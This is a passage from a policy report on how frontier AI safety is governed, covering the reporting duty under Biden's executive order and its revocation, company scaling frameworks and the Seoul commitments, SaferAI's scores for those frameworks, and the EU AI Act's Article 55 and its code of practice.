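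The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which announced that Apple had signed the voluntary commitments, said that the executive order "built on" them. This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment shaped a legal requirement, but weaker evidence that the voluntary practice had first proved workable. The order came only three months after the commitments, too soon to learn much from them, and the same White House was responsible for both.

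The new duty was also narrow. It did not require developers to run any particular test before release, so a developer that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. It set no acceptable level of risk and gave Commerce no way to block a release. In the Heron example, the developer would have had to send the government its reassuring biological results, but the order would not have required it to give the testers better tools.

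### What the government collected

Commerce, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, just inside the order's 90-day deadline. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share vital information, "especially AI safety test results". Later that year, the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the exercise as a "pilot survey".

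In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reporting quarterly. Under the draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), companies would have notified it of large training runs planned for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. The survey may therefore have collected more about companies' plans, computers and security than about the tests of finished models.

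The voluntary commitments included a promise to publish, but the law keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so the public can't check them. Confidentiality may have made companies more candid, but it also kept other developers, researchers and state legislators from learning how the testing was done.

The secrecy came with the legal authority Biden used. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that the order based its testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law meant to secure national defence. The act lets the government demand information to study whether American industry can support that defence. The bureau therefore had to justify requiring AI safety reports on defence grounds. It argued that weapons makers would build these models into their products,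 that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents, and that adversaries might use them to develop weapons. That reasoning suits tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks much better than tests for discrimination.

### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He notified Congress in March, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, the January order revoked 67 of Biden's orders, more than any previous order had revoked. CIO Dive reported that Trump considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

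The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from AI developers less than 15 months after Biden gave it. It also removed the order that the proposed quarterly rule relied on. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), never took effect. The Defense Production Act did not change.

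The voluntary commitments survived the revocation of Biden's executive order. The companies had promised to keep them only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. If the companies had treated the order as that regulation, they could have dropped the overlapping promises when it took effect, and after the revocation neither the promises nor the legal duties would have remained in force. The White House evidently did not read the clause that way, since it accepted Apple's signature nine months after issuing the order. But the text leaves unclear whether a promise revives if the law that replaced it is withdrawn, and future commitments with an expiry clause should specify this.

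Biden's order relied on executive power alone, so it took effect in under three months, without a vote in Congress. But the president could use only powers that an earlier Congress had granted for other purposes, and his successor could cancel the order without showing that the reports were useless. A final rule would have been somewhat safer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before repealing one. Only Congress could have put the duty in a statute, which a new president could not revoke alone.

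Without the order, federal policy depended on companies' cooperation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, described voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually governing the most capable AI systems, and as the weakest design of the six governance arrangements in the study. This is one analyst's judgment. SB 53 had taken effect by then, but it is a state law.

In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the administration's view of the danger, Trump signed a new order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. The White House and developers reached a further agreement in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the June order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and suggested that Congress consider whether to require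 testing.

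## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2025

The White House commitments required companies to look for dangers in their models, but not to decide in advance what they would do if they found one. Companies began to set out those decisions in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, two months after it signed the White House commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had done so. By then, California and the European Union had given these frameworks a role in their laws.

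### From test result to release decision

Anthropic took the idea from ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, and modelled its version loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by their risk of causing a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1, because it can't cause a catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to help an attacker much, and Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to operate on its own.

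Each level came with safeguards for storing the model, mainly to prevent theft of its weights, and for letting people use it. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards.

A developer can't test a model continuously during training, so the model may pass a dangerous level between two tests. To leave a margin, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation, and aimed to make the tests give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 60 on an invented scale, for example, the tests should give a warning from 10 upwards. A model with a clean result at 9 would be tested again at 36, above the warning level but below the dangerous one. The method works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute.

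Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, sets a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. If so, testers work out how an attacker might use the model and test it for the skills the attacker would need. They use a version without safety training, because an attacker might steal the weights or find a way past the model's refusals.

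Anthropic then has to show that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it can't, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so an inconclusive test counts against releasing the model under the ordinary safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to release the model. They must tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but they don't need anyone else's approval.

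A model that Anthropic treats as over the threshold needs the ASL-3 safeguards. Red-teamers with realistic resources must be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Security must protect the weights from most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but it doesn't have to stop a foreign state that targets Anthropic specifically. If these safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic can use temporary ones that give the same assurance. Failing that, it must withdraw the model from use or, if the weights aren't secure enough, delete them. It also can't train an equally capable model until its security is good enough.

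Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, under a slightly revised version of the policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need them. Claude Opus 4, the new model, did clearly better on some tests that stood in for steps in weapons work, and some outside red-teamers said it performed differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards and kept studying whether they were necessary. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

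The safeguards included separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, methods of questioning that reliably defeat a model's defences. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file unnoticed.

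The Opus 4 decision is good evidence that a framework can affect a release. Anthropic had decided in advance how to treat an unclear result, and had begun preparing the safeguards after the Claude 3.7 launch, before it knew whether it would need them. But Anthropic set the threshold and judged the safeguards itself. The safeguards were also ready in time, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held back a valuable model without them.

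### Prototypes for regulation

Rules like Anthropic's are called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, made the case for these commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment, because it requires the safeguards only if a model has the dangerous ability. Those who think that will never happen expect to pay for little more than the tests.

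Karnofsky also thought companies would learn things regulators needed to know. In his example, the threshold is a model that gives an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The ideal test would give the model to one group of such people and only books and a search engine to another, then count how many in each built the weapon. Nobody could run that test safely, so companies have to find substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless microbe or written questions on biology. They would learn which substitutes were affordable and informative by trying them.

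He sketched a timetable in which more companies would publish commitments over the next year or two, formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments might be able to regulate in about two years. He didn't expect voluntary commitments to hold back companies that were racing for large profits, and he wanted the eventual law to be stricter than the companies' own rules. But California passed a law in 2025, before the industry had established standards or an auditing profession.

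When Anthropic announced its first safety policy, it said it wanted to provide "useful inspiration to policymakers" and to other companies. In the 2024 version, Anthropic called the policy a possible "prototype" for other companies and hoped it might inform regulators about best practices.

Critics objected early on that a company could write an impressive framework without a workable plan behind it. Few people read the documents closely, so lawmakers might only distinguish companies that had a safety plan from those that didn't. The critics also feared that a law based on company practice would be weaker than one designed around the dangers. Under the frameworks of the time, company leaders mostly decided when safeguards were good enough, and a law that copied this would leave the decision with them.

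Defenders replied that even a poor plan is useful to a government, because once companies have publicly agreed to assess a danger, officials can require them to publish the results, and a company that refuses has to explain why. This argument holds only if officials make further demands, and the history of coal ash regulation shows that they may wait instead.

### What companies promised in Seoul

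The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The companies repeated the eight White House promises almost item by item and added a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

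Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and make it possible to tell whether a model had done so. It also had to say how it would keep risks below the thresholds. The signatories promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

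The signatories agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified. They also agreed to explain how outsiders took part in their assessments, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying it didn't involve any.

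Under the Seoul commitments, companies chose their own risk thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". At the Seoul summit, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

Companies' record already gave reason to doubt that they would keep such promises. Four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access it expected. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

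Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written one by mid-2024, well before the Paris deadline. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and didn't publish a final version until August. NVIDIA was also late, and an earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that had not published a framework.

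Six signatories still had no framework at the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. The commitments led most of the best-known American developers to produce frameworks, but they carried no penalty for missing the deadline and did not apply to companies that had not signed.

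### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), from the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how a framework identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, its safeguards, and its governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the company never mentioned it, to 100 per cent, if the company met it to the highest possible standard. Unlike Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the assessment considered only what the frameworks promised, not what companies had done.

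| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysis and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
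| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 and 10 on two criteria and another scored 10 and 80, each would average 45, but a company that took the best from both would average 80. On the actual criteria, the hypothetical company would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that better frameworks are feasible now.

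That inference needs some caution, because promises are easier to write than to keep. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily make an ambitious promise, since it may not have to act on it for years. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a developer outside the five that the study counts as leading in capability.

### Vague wording and missing limits

Many of the promises leave the company free to do nothing. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, or would take it "as appropriate". For example, xAI wrote in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". If the developer of the imaginary model Heron had promised only that it might allow two weeks of outside red-teaming, it could have cut this to three days without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues gave such language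 lower scores than firm commitments.

The frameworks also lack clear limits on how likely and how bad a harm may be. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance below 1 per cent of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies set a limit in this form. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't state an acceptable probability for such a harm. Most companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None set a firm number for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

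Without these numbers, an outsider can't check whether the safeguards are strong enough for the danger. The Seoul signatories had promised thresholds that somebody could check, so omitting the numbers fails to meet their own standard as well as SaferAI's.

Some companies judged a model's risk partly by what their competitors had done. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model might not cross it if a rival had already released something similar. In 2023 Anthropic had rejected this reasoning because it could lead to a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. By 2025, its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had developed the same dangerous abilities, though it would then have to acknowledge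 the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A developer may see little benefit in holding back alone, but if every company adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

The frameworks barely covered some areas. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

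### Who checks the company

Most of the companies also did not promise internal audits, in which employees who don't manage the risks themselves examine whether the company's controls work. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it said its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It didn't make clear whether the auditors would judge how the company handled AI risks or just check that staff had followed procedure.

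Outside audits were somewhat more common. G42 promised one every year. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required reports without judging whether their conclusions were right. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

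Responsible Care had the same weakness in its first decade, when chemical companies graded their own progress. The AI companies had some internal checks. OpenAI's board could reverse a decision by management, and Anthropic's employees could report violations anonymously. These checks depend on people the company appoints or employs, and they give regulators and the public little information.

### Commitments that weakened

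xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. The August version has no such promise, and says only that xAI "may" give outsiders unredacted copies of what it publishes. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "may notify". xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

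Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the framework with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to find out who is responsible.

A company may have good reasons for such changes, such as learning that a threshold was badly chosen or wanting to simplify the document without changing what its staff do. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes in their approach publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length, which lets outsiders judge the change.

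Anthropic had loosened some commitments before that. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The 2024 version of its policy required an assessment against the ASL-4 thresholds only before releasing such a model. The 2023 policy also called for tests every three months and expected many dozens of hours of expert red-teaming on each topic. The 2024 version extended the interval to six months and did not specify the hours. These changes may have been sensible, since the 2023 policy was a first attempt, but a law that copied that policy would have prevented Anthropic from making them on its own.

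### How much the low scores prove

SaferAI's scores, like those of Wang and colleagues, do not reflect a company's unpublished procedures or the quality of its work. A company can earn points for setting a clear capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It may also break its promises. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a report on its tests.

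The scoring also involves judgment, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. The study discloses this, but it's still a reason to be careful with G42's rank. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' research and other conduct, put Google DeepMind far ahead. The low scores overall are therefore more informative than small differences between companies.

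The scores were measured against a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, while the first AI framework was only two years old. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. This excuse is stronger for risk analysis than for governance. Nobody may yet know how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic, and even the best provisions on risk analysis reached only 39 per cent. But banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without any scientific advance. The best governance provisions reached 75 per cent, against a median of 20.

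A flexible framework can still help a company learn, because its staff can change a test or threshold that turns out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the existing frameworks are better suited to this kind of learning than to outside accountability. That is a problem for a law like California's, under which a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to do what it considered appropriate.

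## The European Union's legal duty and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, whether or not the developers have published a safety framework. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. The legal duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it a year later.

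### Which models count

The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must arise from a model's unusual abilities and be able to spread through the many products built on it. The term is wider than its counterparts in American laws on catastrophic risk, which mostly cover deaths and very large financial losses.

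As the law firm Steptoe explains, a model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer whose model reaches the threshold, or will reach it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but has to make that case itself.

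The European threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the Californian law however dangerous it was, while the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk. Efficient training methods make a count of operations less reliable, and the power to designate models also helps with this, provided officials notice the model. Developers with small revenues aren't exempt, nor are those based outside the EU. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Open-source models with systemic risk also fall under the duty, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

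### Four obligations

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to do four things:

- evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is another name for red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
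- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

Unlike the White House commitments, Article 55 requires companies to reduce the risks they find. But it doesn't specify how much risk may remain, which dangers the tests must cover or who should run them. The Act leaves such details to European technical standards. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the obligations they cover. Until a standard exists, a company can rely on a code of practice to show compliance.

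### From framework to release decision

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns systemic risk, and that chapter contains ten commitments. The code's vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who had each led research on managing the risks of frontier AI.

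A signatory first writes what the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. According to the law firm Kennedys, the framework should cover every model the company is developing, selling or using. It must define the company's limits on risk and estimate when a future model will pass the next limit. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

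For each model, the company must then examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each one could lead to harm. The developer of the imaginary model Heron left cyberattacks out of its framework, but would have to examine them here.

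The company analyses each risk using model evaluations, evidence from outside the model such as past incidents, and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try to draw out everything the model can do and to match the tools and skills that real users and attackers are likely to have. Heron's biological tests would not have met this requirement.

The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the results with tiers it has set in advance, usually as levels of ability. It must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. Suppose a company judges that a model scoring 80 on a test of cyberattack skills would be too dangerous, and that its tests may underestimate ability by up to 15 points. A model that scores 70 would be too close to the limit,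 because its real ability could be 85. The company would have to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, then assess the risk again.

This is stricter than a promise to "consider" a delay, although the company still chooses the number 80. The AI Office may challenge a limit that looks too generous, but the code sets no common limit to compare it with.

The company has to write a Model Report that describes the model, the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead with the release. It normally sends this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, but it may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim report. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release, whereas Britain's offshore regulator has to accept each safety case.

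After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and updates the report when its conclusions may no longer hold. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to someone's health within 15.

The public learns much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. California's SB 53 relies more on publication, so journalists and researchers can do some of the checking that the EU leaves to officials.

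### Outside evaluators and their exceptions

The code requires both the company's own staff and independent outsiders to evaluate a model. The outsiders need expertise in the danger they are testing for and suitable security for the information they handle. There are two exceptions.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks have already proved acceptable. A smaller version of Heron might qualify if it did no better than the original on any relevant test and had no new features that could make it more dangerous. This saves evaluators from repeating the same work on dozens of variants, but an error in the assessment of the original model could carry over to all of them.

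The second exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In 2025 few organisations could test frontier models for biological or nuclear dangers, so a rule without this exception might have delayed releases because evaluators were busy. But the exception also gives a company little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators, unless the AI Office checks how seriously it searched.

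### Who is responsible inside the company

The code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, the head of research or product might own the risk and manage it day to day. A chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product development, would support and monitor that work. A committee of the board would oversee both, and internal auditors would give assurance that the system worked.

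Each of these people needs enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. The division of roles is meant to keep the person who wants to launch a model from being the only judge of its safety. The European Commission report compares this division with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. The report appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the code, which suggests that signatories needed more guidance on what the commitment meant.

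### What came from the companies

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the code's third draft with the safety frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The drafters were therefore mostly asking for things that part of the industry already did or had promised to do.

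A relevant passage could be much weaker than the measure it matched, and similarity doesn't prove that the drafters copied the companies. But the Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the code, and by then the Seoul commitments were the main international agreement on frontier models. The code's central document is a safety framework whose tiers work like the companies' capability thresholds. Together, these facts support the precursor argument better than the similarity alone would.

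| Subject | Company frameworks in 2025 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Each company chose its own list | Four compulsory dangers and a search for others |
| Limits | Capability thresholds, often vague | Measurable tiers with a safety margin |
| Outside testing | Often optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Internal audit | No promise from seven of twelve companies | A named part of the company must provide assurance |
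| Full assessment | Stayed inside the company | Goes to the AI Office |

The code went furthest beyond company practice on governance and reporting, where other industries had well-tested methods. It went less far on risk limits, where the drafters, like the companies, relied mainly on AI capability levels and did not require a maximum probability for a given harm.

### The dispute over the draft

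Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the code. In March 2025 CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the draft still required burdensome external risk assessments. Industry argued that a code meant to explain the Act should not add duties to it.

The Act gives this argument some support. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, and a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, refers to "internal or independent external testing". But companies sign the code voluntarily, and Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art. Some leading developers already used outside testers. As more companies adopt outside testing, it becomes harder for the others to argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation can omit it.

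Industry got part of what it wanted. The March draft would have required outsiders to assess systemic risk more broadly, including by evaluating models, but the final code requires them only to evaluate models. An outside tester might therefore find that a model can help with a cyberattack but not have to judge whether the company's decision to release it was reasonable.

Critics thought the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in April 2025 that model developers had dedicated workshops with the drafters while other participants had fewer opportunities to be heard. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected when the March draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights largely optional. The final text requires companies to consider these risks when looking for dangers, but does not include them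 among the four that every signatory must assess. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies' discretion and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents.

It's hard to tell how much of the change came from lobbying. The drafters also needed a text that companies could follow and would sign, and a weaker text might have been better in places. But outside pressure was considerable. According to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025), the Trump administration urged the EU in April 2025 to abandon the code, and technology companies wanted the Act's deadlines postponed if the guidance was late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June that some parts of the Act might have to wait, but that the rules for advanced models would apply in August as planned,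 which they did. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education and the courts, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Signing, and refusing to sign

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission says xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

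Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't exempt it from Article 55. Under the article's closing paragraphs, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Commission has said it may send more requests for information to companies outside the code, since it will know less about how they comply. It can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

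Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company is complying with the law, because only following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. But a signatory knows roughly what the AI Office will look for. A company that signed the code and later left it would still have the legal duty under Article 55, which only the EU's legislature can repeal. Google, by contrast, could drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance by itself.

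### Powers and penalties

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The Commission has also adopted a regulation that requires it to specify what technical access it needs for an evaluation and sets procedures for fines.

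The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the Act's rules on these models, ignoring an order or obstructing an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation.

Companies had a year to prepare between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. They have longer for models already on the market, for which the rules become enforceable only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

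### The first information requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late to fit Euractiv's report. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend, which may be the source of the later date.

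Virkkunen said in October, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

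The Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. Industry had tried to keep external evaluation out of the code, and it became one of the first subjects officials asked about. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

### Does the duty cover testing?

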